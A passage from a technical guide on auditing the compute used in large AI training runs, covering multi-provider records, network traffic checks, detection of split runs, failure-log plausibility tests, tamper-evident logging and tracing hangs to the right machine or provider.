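A chain of matching codes can also reveal training missing from the records. If someone trained the model at an undeclared provider between two declared ones, the checkpoint leaving the first declared provider would differ from the one entering the second. The chain cannot expose extra training before its first link or after its last. The trainer can close the first gap by committing to the random starting weights and the seed that generates them, and the second by tying the last checkpoint to the delivered model. These checks show that each declared stretch of training starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, but they don't prove that a provider's machines trained honestly between checkpoints.

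A handover between providers can inflate the step count, as a restart can. Suppose the first provider's machines reach step 60,000 of a 100,000-step run, but the last usable checkpoint is from step 58,000. The next provider resumes from that checkpoint and computes 42,000 steps, so the two records add up to 102,000. The auditor should include the 2,000 repeated steps in the hardware total but not in the token count in 6ND.

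### Runs on several providers at once

When providers work at the same time, the auditor matches their records round by round. In a DiLoCo run whose replicas wait for each other, every replica holds the same shared weights after each exchange. The providers' commitments to those weights should match if every replica adds up the updates in the same order and number format. Different chips may round differently, and then the auditor has to compare the weights themselves and allow for small differences. If the replicas don't wait, their copies of the weights may never all agree, and the auditor has to rely on the event log.

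An auditor can easily count work twice by adding up global counters. Training software often prints the number of tokens the whole run has processed, and it prints the same number on every machine. If these counters end at 1.1 trillion tokens in logs from two providers, the run processed 1.1 trillion tokens, not 2.2 trillion. To add up work across providers, the auditor needs each replica's own count.

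Covenant-72B, the model trained over the public internet, is a useful real example because its operators were independent and had no reason to trust each other. After every round, each participant, typically using eight NVIDIA B200 chips, uploaded its update to its own storage space at the cloud company Cloudflare, in a location visible to everyone on the network. The run's validating program then published its selection, and every participant downloaded the selected updates.

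The program scores a participant's update by measuring the model's loss on a small batch of data before and after applying it. To save time, it tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking, while faster checks on everyone confirm that they are active and synchronized with the shared model. Each participant also has its own assigned data. If an update reduces the loss more on random data than on the assigned data, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.

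This records contributions better than any cloud invoice, but it is much less reliable for identifying who made them. The organisers counted participants by their identifiers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Lidin and colleagues report 70 participants as a lower bound, since an identifier can change hands. The scores also measure how useful an update was, not how much computing went into it, so a participant that did less work than expected but did it well might still have scored respectably.

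On average, participants submitted 24.4 updates in each round and the program used 16.9 of them, leaving out about 31%. If the 1.1 trillion tokens count only the updates that the program used, the run took about 5,500 rounds. With eight chips per participant and 20 minutes of computing per round, the participants whose updates were included used about 250,000 chip-hours, and the others used about 110,000 more. A trainer in this position could defend a claim of either 250,000 or 360,000 chip-hours, as long as it said whether the total included work on unused updates.

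### Checking the network traffic

Replicas at different providers have to exchange data, and the amount follows from the size of the model. With 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full exchange is

70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 140 GB

If the trainer says that two sites exchanged updates 2,000 times, each should have sent

2,000 × 140 GB = 280 TB

and received as much, before any compression. Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster but only sometimes bill for it, so the auditor should ask for the meter readings and not just the invoices. Units matter here too, since 280 TB is about 255 in the binary units that some meters also label "TB".

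Meter readings of 300 TB each way would fit the claim, with 20 TB left for checkpoints, training data and software. Readings of 30 TB would not, unless the trainer compressed the updates or exchanged them less often than it said. The calculation assumes that each site merges its replicas' updates and sends one combined update. If ten replicas at each site sent theirs separately, the expected traffic would be 2,800 TB, so the auditor needs to know the communication plan before judging the readings.

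Compression can greatly reduce the expected traffic. For Covenant-72B, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for 4,096 values at 2 bytes each, a reduction by a factor of 73. (Lidin and colleagues give a factor of more than 146, which fits a comparison with 4-byte values.) The same method would reduce the 280 TB in the example to 3.8 TB, which is no longer a distinctive amount of data because the text for a run of 1.1 trillion tokens takes up about 4.4 TB at 4 bytes per token.

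The timing of the traffic then becomes more informative than the volume. Covenant-72B's participants repeatedly computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds. Bursts like these should occur at the same times in two providers' records. If one provider's clock were five minutes wrong, its bursts would appear to fall during the other's computing, but the auditor can shift one record's timestamps until the bursts match. With evenly spaced bursts, the auditor would not notice an error of exactly one round, so it helps to find an irregular event, such as an interruption, in both records.

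Covenant-72B's published figures are a good test of the method because they are inconsistent as printed. At the compression described, each update for the 72-billion-parameter model is about 1.97 GB. Lidin and colleagues give upload speeds of up to 110 megabits per second and download speeds of up to 500. At those speeds, uploading one update takes 143 seconds and downloading 19 others takes 10 minutes, yet they report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The speeds are most likely in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the downloads 75, close to the reported time. An auditor who found this discrepancy in a client's records should ask for the raw byte counts rather than suspect fraud.

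Unless the auditor has installed network taps, they have only the providers' meters, which record how much data moved and where it went, but not what it was. A trainer could send meaningless data to make up the volume, so far too little traffic can refute a claim, but the right amount supports it only weakly. The destination may not help much either. Covenant-72B's updates all travelled through Cloudflare's storage, so a participant's meter would show traffic to Cloudflare and not to the other participants. For a run like that, the auditor also needs the storage company's records.

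### Finding work that the trainer did not declare

So far the trainer has been willing to name its providers. A trainer that wants to stay out of a regulator's sight could deliberately spread a run so that no provider sees enough of it to raise concern. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could usually catch this. They make five assumptions:

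- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of the most advanced models.
- Providers can record the important measurements for each workload without invading the customer's privacy.
- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers can share information about large workloads and their owners, with each other or with a central body.
- Developers want a new model within a reasonable time, which the paper takes to be at most about 18 months.

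In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first sorts workloads by their total compute, their rate of computing, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload that exceeds the limits on all three is probably training, and one that exceeds only one or two is potentially training. The limit on total compute has to be well below the legal threshold, because several small workloads may add up to a large one. They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26.

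The method then adds up each customer's suspect workloads over every possible stretch of time. It combines workloads that ran one after another, workloads that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. If a combination exceeds the legal threshold, or would reach it quickly enough to matter, the customer goes on a list for inspection. Seferis and Fist think the resulting false alarms are tolerable because so few companies train at this scale.

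A provider can sort its own workloads on its own, but adding them up across providers takes cooperation. The providers would have to use the same identifier for the same customer and compare traffic records, because one provider's meter shows where the data went but not what was running there. Seferis and Fist call this sharing technically easy and say the main difficulties are political and legal. That seems right, but the method still lacks its most important input, because none of the export rules described above requires providers to pool records of their customers' training.

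The method also fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this weakness but thought such training unlikely, partly because the experiments they knew of had tested loosely connected training only on models of up to about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times that size, so the small scale of past experiments is now much less reassuring, although the model's training used only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the legal thresholds. Seferis and Fist also haven't tried the method on real provider records. Their argument from assumptions is fairly good, but it gives little indication of how many innocent customers would end up on the list.

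### The confidentiality objection

Trainers have good reasons to object to having their records collected and matched. Competitors can use the size of a cluster and the dates of a run to work out when a new model is coming. Detailed measurements from the chips may reveal something about the model's design or even its data. Some providers also train models of their own, so a trainer may not want them to share information about its runs, and sharing clients' details between competitors could raise antitrust problems. Trainers may also worry about governments gaining access to the records. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence work.

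Heim and colleagues argue mainly that providers already hold most of the useful records and need not look at code or data. Providers could keep the details to themselves, give regulators only totals, and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The scheme would also apply to very few customers. In the longer run, secure areas on the chips might let a trainer prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest, although nobody had fully tested this in production when Heim and colleagues wrote.

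Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. This probably protects customers' anonymity less than it seems to. Each customer's identifier has to be the same at every provider or the matching fails, and only a handful of companies rent tens of thousands of chips at a time, so anyone in the industry who saw the size and dates of a reservation could make a good guess at the customer's name.

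A commissioned audit can use a simpler solution, in which each provider sends its records only to the auditor. The auditor can first ask for daily chip-hours and traffic totals, then request finer detail only for the days that don't match. The trainer has agreed to the audit, and no provider learns anything about the others. A regulator searching for an undeclared run cannot work this way, because it has to ask about customers who have not agreed to an audit, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

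## What job logs and failure reports show

To find out what the chips were doing, the auditor needs the logs that the training software, servers and chips produce during the run. The trainer controls most of these logs, so they are weaker evidence than a provider's bill. But a run on thousands of chips breaks down constantly, so anyone faking the logs would also have to fake the breakdowns convincingly.

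### The records a run leaves

The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, records when each job started and stopped, which servers it used and how it ended. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 11 months of these records from two Meta clusters. Jobs there could last at most seven days, so a longer run had to be split into several jobs. When a failed health check stopped a job, the scheduler restarted it under the same job number, so an auditor who counts job numbers will miss these restarts. One job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times. Scheduler records are evidence of a run's dates, size and number of restarts, but whoever operates the scheduler can alter them, and on rented servers that operator may be the trainer.

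The training software logs the loss at each step, usually with the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size. These are the only records here that show a model learning, but the trainer can alter them freely. They often contain two sets of values for the same steps, for legitimate reasons. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who sometimes went back several steps after changing the code and reran them to confirm that the new loss values matched the old ones exactly. The auditor should count these repeated steps in the same way as steps repeated at a handover between providers.

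Checkpoints are large enough to leave traces outside the training software. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers of a 504-chip cluster. Lablup, an infrastructure software company, found 523 checkpoints in 55 days by looking only for bursts of writing to storage. In the main stage of training, they were about 2 hours 13 minutes apart. Each checkpoint was about 1,295 GB, close to the 1,224 GB that a model of this size should need at 12 bytes per weight, the rule used earlier for checkpoints. The bursts therefore fit both the claimed model and the claimed schedule. Lablup measured the bursts from the servers, but a separate storage company could keep its own record, which the trainer could not easily alter. The trainer could still write meaningless files of the right size at the right times.

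When an NVIDIA chip fails, its driver may write a numbered error code, called an XID, to the server's system log. Code 79, for example, means that the server has lost contact with the chip. A code supports the trainer's explanation of a particular restart, but a missing code is only weak evidence against it. In Lablup's data, the codes located only 10 of 21 failures. On the larger of Meta's two clusters, 57% of failures in the connection between chip and server occurred without the expected code. Anyone with administrator rights on the server can edit its system log, and a trainer that rents whole servers usually has those rights.

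Health checks are small programs that test each server and take faulty ones out of service. On Meta's clusters, they run every five minutes. A provider that runs its own checks can store the results where the trainer can't reach them, so these results are the best test of the trainer's account. If the trainer attributes a crash at 14:05 to a dead server, the provider should have a record of a server failing at about that time. Kokolis and colleagues linked a crash to a fault if a check found the fault in the ten minutes before the job ended or the five minutes after. That window is too narrow for a run that hangs. At ByteDance, a hung job wrote nothing to its log until it timed out after 30 or 60 minutes, so the logged crash could come an hour after the fault.

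A verifier can also compare crash times with checkpoint times. Random faults should fall anywhere between two checkpoints, so on average they should lose about half an interval of training. The 23 abnormal terminations in Lablup's data lost an average of 0.98 hours, close to half the usual checkpoint interval. Some lost only a few minutes because operators had stopped the run just after a checkpoint. If every "hardware failure" in a log comes just after a checkpoint, somebody was probably stopping the run on purpose.

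### Making later changes visible

A trainer can protect a log against later editing by chaining its entries with a hash function, the same tool that produces commitments to checkpoints. Each entry gets a code that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

code(n) = hash(code(n − 1) followed by entry n)

Changing one entry changes its code and every later code. In the simple version built for *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a short program recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

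The chain gives no protection if the trainer keeps the only copy. The trainer can change entry 5,000 of 100,000 and recompute the 95,001 codes from there on, which takes an ordinary computer about a second and leaves the chain consistent. Crosby and Wallach therefore argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that outsiders must receive the codes as the log grows and check that later codes extend earlier ones. If the trainer sends the latest code to the auditor every night, it can rewrite at most the current day's entries undetected. Signing the codes stops the trainer from later denying that it issued them. The trainer can also file signed statements with an independent service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, from the internet standards body IETF, compares this to using a notary.

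A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that their system can't keep "junk" out of the log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect entries written before an attacker takes control of the machine, but a dishonest trainer has control from the first entry. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) built a chained log for small AI agents and could reproduce the recorded actions exactly, but warns that even this doesn't prove the recorder was honest.

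A log can have gaps even if nobody deleted entries. When Zhao and colleagues put earlier logging systems under heavy load, the systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. But those systems record a server's low-level activity, which can produce entries very quickly. Overload is a much less plausible explanation for gaps in a training log with one entry every 20 seconds.

### Meta's interruption count

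*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) is the best published failure report for a large run. It reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 chips, and classifies 678 of the interruptions.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
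| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty chip computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Bad numerical results | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Storage drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The rows that clearly describe hardware add up to about 65%, so the 78% must include some ambiguous rows, such as timeouts or reboots. An auditor who compares hardware shares between two reports should first check which rows each share includes.

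The job spent between 95% and 97% of its time training. With eight chips per server, 32,000 chips fill 4,000 servers, so the expected number of interruptions is

2.3 × 4 = 9.2 per day

At 9.2 interruptions a day, 678 interruptions represent about 74 days of training. Losing 3% to 5% of each day works out to about five to eight minutes per interruption, which is plausible for a well-prepared restart. An auditor can do the same arithmetic on a trainer's log, and should investigate if the average restart takes only ten seconds.

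### A plausibility test

At Meta's rate, a run of this size would have about 830 interruptions over 90 days. If a trainer claims such a run but produces a log with only five, the difference needs explaining. If failures occur independently, the chance of a given day passing without an interruption is about 1 in 10,000.

Other runs suggest how much the expected number can vary. ByteDance's report covers two production runs on 9,600 chips, managed by ByteRobust, a system that detects faults and restarts training automatically. The table excludes restarts that ByteDance's engineers made to change code or data, and uses 30-day months. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B uses Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, which Lablup cites.

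| Run or cluster | Servers | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| Meta, 32,000-chip job | about 4,000 | 2.3 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | about 1,000 | 2.3 |
| ByteDance, one-month mixture-of-experts run | 1,200 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 3.8 |
| Lablup, 504-chip cluster | 60 to 63 | 4.9 to 7.1 |
| Meta, larger research cluster | about 2,000 | 6.5 |

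Lablup has two rates because its records support two counts. The monitoring data show 17 failure events, such as broken hardware, and the training software's records show 23 sessions that ended abnormally. Neither count is wrong, since they measure different things, but an auditor who got one from a provider and the other from the trainer could easily mistake the difference for concealment.

At the rates in the table, 4,000 servers running for 90 days would have between about 500 and 2,600 interruptions. This range is so wide that the test could miss a large exaggeration. If the trainer had used 16,000 chips instead of the claimed 32,000, Meta's rate would give about 410 interruptions, only a little below the range. The test is also almost useless for small runs. At Meta's rate, a 30-day run on 128 chips would have about one interruption on average, and a one-in-three chance of having none.

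An honest trainer may submit a log with almost no interruptions because it recorded only full restarts and left out failures that the software handled without stopping the run. The auditor should then ask for the provider's lower-level records, which should still list the broken servers.

Logs of real training runs also contain planned restarts. ByteDance's engineers restarted the three-month run 20 times and the one-month run 31 times in this way, and stored every code change in a database. Utilisation improved by a factor of 1.25 in the first run and 1.58 in the second, in jumps that came with faster versions of the code. An auditor who sees similar jumps in a trainer's log can look for matching code changes.

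### Why one cluster's rate cannot convict another

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, or 80 a day. That is nearly three times the rate their own 32,000-chip job would suggest. At that job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the 12,500 servers holding 100,000 chips would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes.

The 18-minute figure is called an estimate in one place and production data in another, without explanation. The failure rate for Meta's larger research cluster, which used older chips, would give a failure every 17.7 minutes on 100,000 chips. The estimate may come from that cluster, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, an auditor who used the lower rate to judge a run of that size would find nearly three times as many failures as expected, and could wrongly accuse an honest trainer of inventing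 them.

The failure rate also varies within a single cluster. Kokolis and colleagues found that the larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in one period, and a few servers with bad network links caused many in another. New health checks also raised the measured rate by revealing faults that had probably existed already. A better comparison is with other jobs on the same provider's machines in the same weeks, if the provider can supply totals without naming customers.

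Too many failures can also be a reason for suspicion, because a trainer can use lost time to explain missing chip-hours. Salpekar and colleagues found that a failure could stop a 100,000-chip run for ten minutes. If every failure did so, only eight of every 18 minutes would go into training, an effective training time of 44%. They calculate that their improved method would raise this to 80%. A trainer that achieved 80% but claimed 44% could hide 36% of its chip-hours, or 26 million in a 30-day month, which is not far short of what the whole Llama 3.1 405B run used. The auditor should ask the provider whether the chips were idle during the claimed stoppages. Power readings may not show this, because Meta's system deliberately smooths out sudden changes in power.

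"Effective training time" also has no fixed meaning. Kokolis and colleagues count waiting in the queue and repeating steps since the last checkpoint as lost time. The 44% figure counts only the ten-minute stoppage as lost, so a run with that figure would make less progress than the 44% suggests.

### Runs that carry on without some replicas

Meta's improved method lets the rest of the run continue when one replica fails. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 98,000 chips, divided into 12 replicas. In their calculation, each 18-minute cycle has eight minutes with all 12 replicas working, seven with 11, and three with everything stopped:

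(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68% rather than 80%. The 80% is a projection from a short test, not a measurement over a long run. In the test, the run stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for about 100 seconds more when it returned. The calculation uses a total stall of three minutes, which seems to assume two fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72%.

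The main complication for an auditor is that steps no longer process equal amounts of data. A returning replica copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy one while the others train. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero, and applying the combined update puts it in sync with the others. The step looks complete because all 12 replicas are present, but only 11 trained on any data. In the 18-minute cycle above, an average of 11.5 replicas do useful work while the run is making progress. Multiplying the number of steps by the full batch size would overstate the token count, and with it the 6ND compute estimate, by about 4%.

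To get the right total, the auditor needs these entries for every step:

- which replicas trained, and which sent a zero gradient;
- each replica's position in its share of the data;
- the learning rate that the software actually applied;
- whether any replica had to repeat the step.

Meta's software saves the data positions of all the chips to one small file at every step, but normally saves a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. A returning replica uses this file to continue where it stopped, without skipping data or training on the same batch twice. The auditor can use the file to check for skipped data and repeated batches.

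Salpekar and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate when replicas are missing, in proportion to the square root of the share still working. With 11 of 12 replicas working, the rate drops by about 4%. An auditor who compares the logged learning rate with the planned schedule will see these dips, but they don't indicate that the specification was broken if they match the times when replicas were missing. In experiments on 256 chips, removing replicas caused some fluctuation during training but no distinguishable difference in the final models. This is fairly reassuring for a client, although the models were far smaller than those the method is meant for.

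### What a complete log cannot show

Even a complete log, filed with the auditor every night and consistent with the providers' records, doesn't prove that the chips did the claimed arithmetic. Meta's engineers built a tool that simulates a 100,000-chip run on ordinary processors by going through the steps of the training program while skipping much of the computation. They use it to find bugs, and its timing for one coordination task matched the real cluster's. A dishonest trainer could presumably use a similar tool to produce convincing records of replicas joining, failing and returning, then add an invented loss curve.

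A complete log also doesn't reveal undeclared training or settle the origin claim. Even a log kept honestly can be wrong if a chip returned bad results without an error code or the software attributed a crash to the wrong server.

Chips that recorded their own work would make it harder for the trainer to invent log entries. Shavit's idea is for chips to save snapshots of the weights they hold, ideally signed by the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this is one to five years away. It also proposes re-running parts of the training at a data centre that both sides trust.

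## Tracing an error to the right machine or provider

Many entries in a job log attribute a failure to a particular server, but the person or program that made the attribution can easily get it wrong. In a collective operation, every chip has to wait for the last one to take part. One stalled chip can soon leave thousands of healthy chips waiting, and any of those may be the one that reports the failure.

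The alarm is often a timeout, which means the training software stopped the job because an exchange between chips took too long. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, waits 30 minutes by default. *SCOUT* (2026) cites an analysis of PyTorch jobs in which almost all timeouts arose because chips had fallen out of step. The cause can be a stalled processor, a program that took a different path on one chip, an earlier calculation that never finished, two chips that requested incompatible exchanges, or broken hardware. So when Salpekar and colleagues list 9% of Meta's interruptions as communication timeouts, they are classifying them by symptom rather than cause.

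### One stalled chip

Suppose a run has two replicas, one on chips A1 and A2 at provider A and the other on chips B1 and B2 at provider B. The two chips in a replica combine their results several times per step. At the end of each step, A1 averages gradients with B1, which holds the same part of the model, and A2 does the same with B2. The trainer limits exchanges inside a replica to 30 minutes and gradient exchanges to 10 minutes.

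1. At 14:00, the program on B2 hangs while loading data. It writes no error.
2. B1 reaches the next exchange inside its replica and waits for B2.
3. A1 finishes its calculations, starts the gradient exchange and waits for B1. A moment later, A2 starts its own gradient exchange and waits for B2.
4. At 14:10, A1's timer runs out. The software reports that the exchange between A1 and B1 has timed out, and stops the whole job.

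The only error in the log lists two working chips, and an engineer in a hurry would suspect the network link between the providers. B1 was closer to the fault but had not logged an error because its timer had 20 minutes left. In a large run, each chip belongs to several groups, so the chain from the fault to the first logged error can be much longer.

### Following the waits back

Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that traces a hang back to its source. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it collects records from each chip's communication library, the software that carries out collective operations. When a job hangs, the tool draws a graph of which collective operations are waiting for which others. In the example, both gradient exchanges are waiting for the exchange between B1 and B2. That exchange isn't waiting for any other, so the tool draws a second graph, this time of the chips within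 it, using records of whether each chip joined and whether it then made progress. B1 joined and is waiting for B2, which never joined, so the tool flags B2's server.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool in Meta's own communication library. The tool monitors only a chip's communication, so if a chip hasn't started an exchange, the tool assumes that the exchange already running on that chip is holding it up. It also assumes that the job has hung long enough for every exchange that can finish to have done so, because an analysis run too early could mistake a slow exchange for a stuck one.

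To test their tool, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs, each on hundreds of chips. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the other 2.2%, about 33 hangs, it gave a short list that included the right server, typically because the records didn't show whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. Inside one company, this is a minor nuisance, because engineers can remove both servers and test them. But if the sender and receiver belong to different providers, the auditor needs to know which one was at fault.

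*CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each chip sends and receives data within each exchange. If a chip's count of exchanges has not gone up, it never joined the exchange, and the system identifies it as the cause. If all the chips joined but some are not stuck, those chips probably ran a different operation from the rest. If all of them are stuck, the system identifies the chip that has sent and received the least. *Mycroft* (2025) uses a similar rule, that every chip in an exchange should transmit the same amount of data.

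Gu and colleagues tested CCL-D on 16 chips with faults they introduced themselves, such as paused programs, mismatched operations and failed network cards. They gave CCL-D a tick for all six kinds of hang and slowdown, and gave five older methods one to three ticks each. The ticks don't measure how often CCL-D was right, so they can't be compared with Meta's 97.8%.

| | Meta's tool | CCL-D |
|---|---|---|
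| Test faults | About 1,500 injected hangs | Constructed hangs and slowdowns of six kinds |
| Chips in the test | Hundreds per job | 16 |
| Result | Right server in 97.8% of cases | A tick for every kind of fault |
| Accuracy on natural faults | No figure | No figure |

CCL-D also detected 28 hangs and slowdowns in a month of ordinary use, on jobs of up to 4,000 chips. In the month before, engineers working by hand had detected eight, and spent an average of 47 hours on each hang and 74 on each slowdown. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 diagnoses later proved correct.

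Injected faults are probably easier to trace than natural ones. The tester knows when the fault began and usually introduces one clear fault at a time, whereas natural faults can come and go or overlap. Wan and colleagues describe a natural hang that ByteDance's system narrowed down to six machines. The system removed all six, and several days of stress tests then found that only two were defective. Removing all six was a sensible way to resume the run, but an auditor who read the log as a list of broken machines would have wrongly counted four healthy ones.

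### Faults with misleading symptoms

Si and colleagues describe two failures with equally unhelpful error messages but different causes. In one, a job on about 8,000 chips kept restarting, and the training framework's logs didn't show why. Meta's engineers identified the first exchange that had failed, then the server that had first stopped sending data, and found that the server had a faulty network card. In the other, a developer saw only a generic timeout, which happened because a bug in the developer's model code had kept one chip from joining an exchange. An auditor with only the original messages could not have told which failure was caused by hardware and which by software.

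Engineers can also blame the wrong program. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes VCCL, which the cluster operator Infrawaves developed from NVIDIA's library, NCCL. When some customers installed VCCL, a wrong setting made it load a network component that belonged to NCCL. The two libraries' internal data formats conflicted, and the customers' jobs crashed. The jobs ran normally when the customers went back to NCCL, so VCCL appeared to be at fault.

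In another case, VCCL crashed on a network with inconsistent packet-size settings, while NCCL worked. Infrawaves had built VCCL on NCCL 2.21.5, which couldn't handle the inconsistency, while the customer's system included a component from NCCL 2.24, which could. The different results came from an old and a new version of the same code, although the customer thought it was comparing two libraries. These accounts come from VCCL's developers, who have an interest in clearing it, but in this case VCCL did contain the bug, which it had inherited from NCCL.

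Zhang and colleagues also found that two apparent communication problems had more mundane causes. In one case, a limit of eight processor cores per developer had cut the speed of exchanges to 30% of the ideal. In the other, a wrong fan setting had let one chip overheat.

Even a hardware error code doesn't always mean the hardware is broken. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1,300 incidents on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In one, a job failed with one of NVIDIA's XID codes, and a reboot cleared the error only until training resumed. The cause was a mismatch between the driver version in the user's software package and the one on the virtual machine. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic diagnosis system, which performed much worse on users' own mistakes than on most other faults. The error messages in those cases came from the provider's infrastructure, so the system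 tended to attribute the faults to the infrastructure. An auditor should expect the same bias from anyone who diagnoses faults mainly from error messages.

### Machines that are slow but never fail

Some faulty machines produce no error. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes "grey nodes" on Amazon's clusters, machines that pass the standard health checks but run slowly. When one chip's network card failed, the communication library sent its traffic through another chip's card without raising an alert, and each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Overheating can have a larger effect. A chip at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, compared with 1.93 GHz for a chip at 50°C. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one hot chip can slow the whole job.

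The slow chip is hard to spot because its exchanges look unusually fast. It arrives last, when the others are ready, and so spends little time in the exchange, while the healthy chips record long waits. Salpekar and colleagues therefore look for the chips with the shortest total exchange times. Gu and colleagues use a formula to separate a late chip from a slow network:

P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

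T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times that any chip spent in the exchange, and T_base is the normal time. Suppose an exchange normally takes 10 milliseconds, but most chips spend 50 milliseconds in it and one spends 12. Then P = 38/40 = 0.95. A value near 1 means a chip arrived late, so the cause is the chip that spent only 12 milliseconds. If every chip had spent between 48 and 50 milliseconds, P would be 0.05, which points to the network.

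Amazon's Guard system compares each server's temperature, clock speed, power use and network errors with those of other servers in the same job. It wrongly classified 12.4% of healthy servers as slow and missed 7.8% of the slow ones. At those rates, in a cluster with 20 slow servers and 980 healthy ones, Guard would flag about 18 of the slow servers and 122 of the healthy ones. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence against a server. Amazon's engineers run a further test on a flagged server before they return it to service, and one or two hours is enough for this test.

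With Guard, the average training step fell from 17 seconds to 10, and Liu and colleagues credit much of the improved utilisation to removing slow servers. On 1,000 chips, 100,000 steps would take 472,000 chip-hours at the old speed and 278,000 at the new one, although the 6ND estimate of training compute would be the same. An auditor who finds too many chip-hours but few failures should ask for temperature and clock-speed records before suspecting undeclared training.

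### What a wrong attribution does to an audit

Attributing a fault to the wrong machine or provider often makes no difference to the total compute. If every chip sat idle for half an hour, the run lost half an hour, whichever server was at fault. Wrong attribution matters when the auditor has to divide the work, the cost or the blame.

Suppose a run can continue without a missing replica. Providers A and B each run a replica on 4,000 chips, and B's hangs for 30 minutes while A's keeps training. If the log lists A's replica as the missing one, the auditor will credit B with 2,000 chip-hours of training it didn't do and A with 2,000 too few. The total will still be right, so checking it won't reveal the mistake.

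An honest provider can also lose money if a trainer records bugs in its own code as hardware failures, because the trainer may be entitled to a refund for broken hardware but not for bugs. Trainers often have the chance to do this. Over a year on the clusters that Gu and colleagues studied, 58.9% of hangs came from chips running inconsistent operations, and 29.3% from hardware or driver faults. False hardware entries also raise the provider's apparent failure rate, which the auditor may use to judge whether other failures are plausible.

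If the trainer removes the wrong server, the faulty one stays in service, where it may crash the job again or return wrong results without reporting an error. The auditor can test an attribution with little work by checking whether the same failure came back after the trainer removed the server. If it did, the diagnosis was probably wrong. If it didn't, the diagnosis is more believable, though an intermittent fault can disappear for a while on its own.

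### Disputes between providers

In a run across several providers, the trainer has the best view of the whole chain, but it has a stake in the result. Its communication library runs on every chip, so the trainer can graph the waits across all the providers, but it can't inspect their switches, cooling or power supplies. Each provider can inspect its own equipment, but not the trainer's settings or the other providers' records. Even with a single provider, the incidents that Yang and colleagues studied took a median of 52.5 hours to resolve, and the researchers attribute much of the delay to this split in knowledge. With several providers, each also has a reason to blame the others or the trainer's code.

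Their clocks may also disagree. Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, ran a language model as part of a chain of programs on separate machines and shifted the timestamps at one stage. A shift of 3 milliseconds caused no trouble, but at 5 milliseconds the records showed messages arriving before they were sent, although the system itself worked normally. In early trials, automatic time services could undo the researchers' manual clock corrections, in some cases leaving clocks wrong by more than 600 milliseconds, so the researchers switched those services off during the test runs. They didn't test a training run, but the same problem would arise in one. In the example of the stalled chip, B1 may have started waiting only a fraction of a second before A1. A clock error of 600 milliseconds could reverse that order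 and make it look as if provider A had stalled first.

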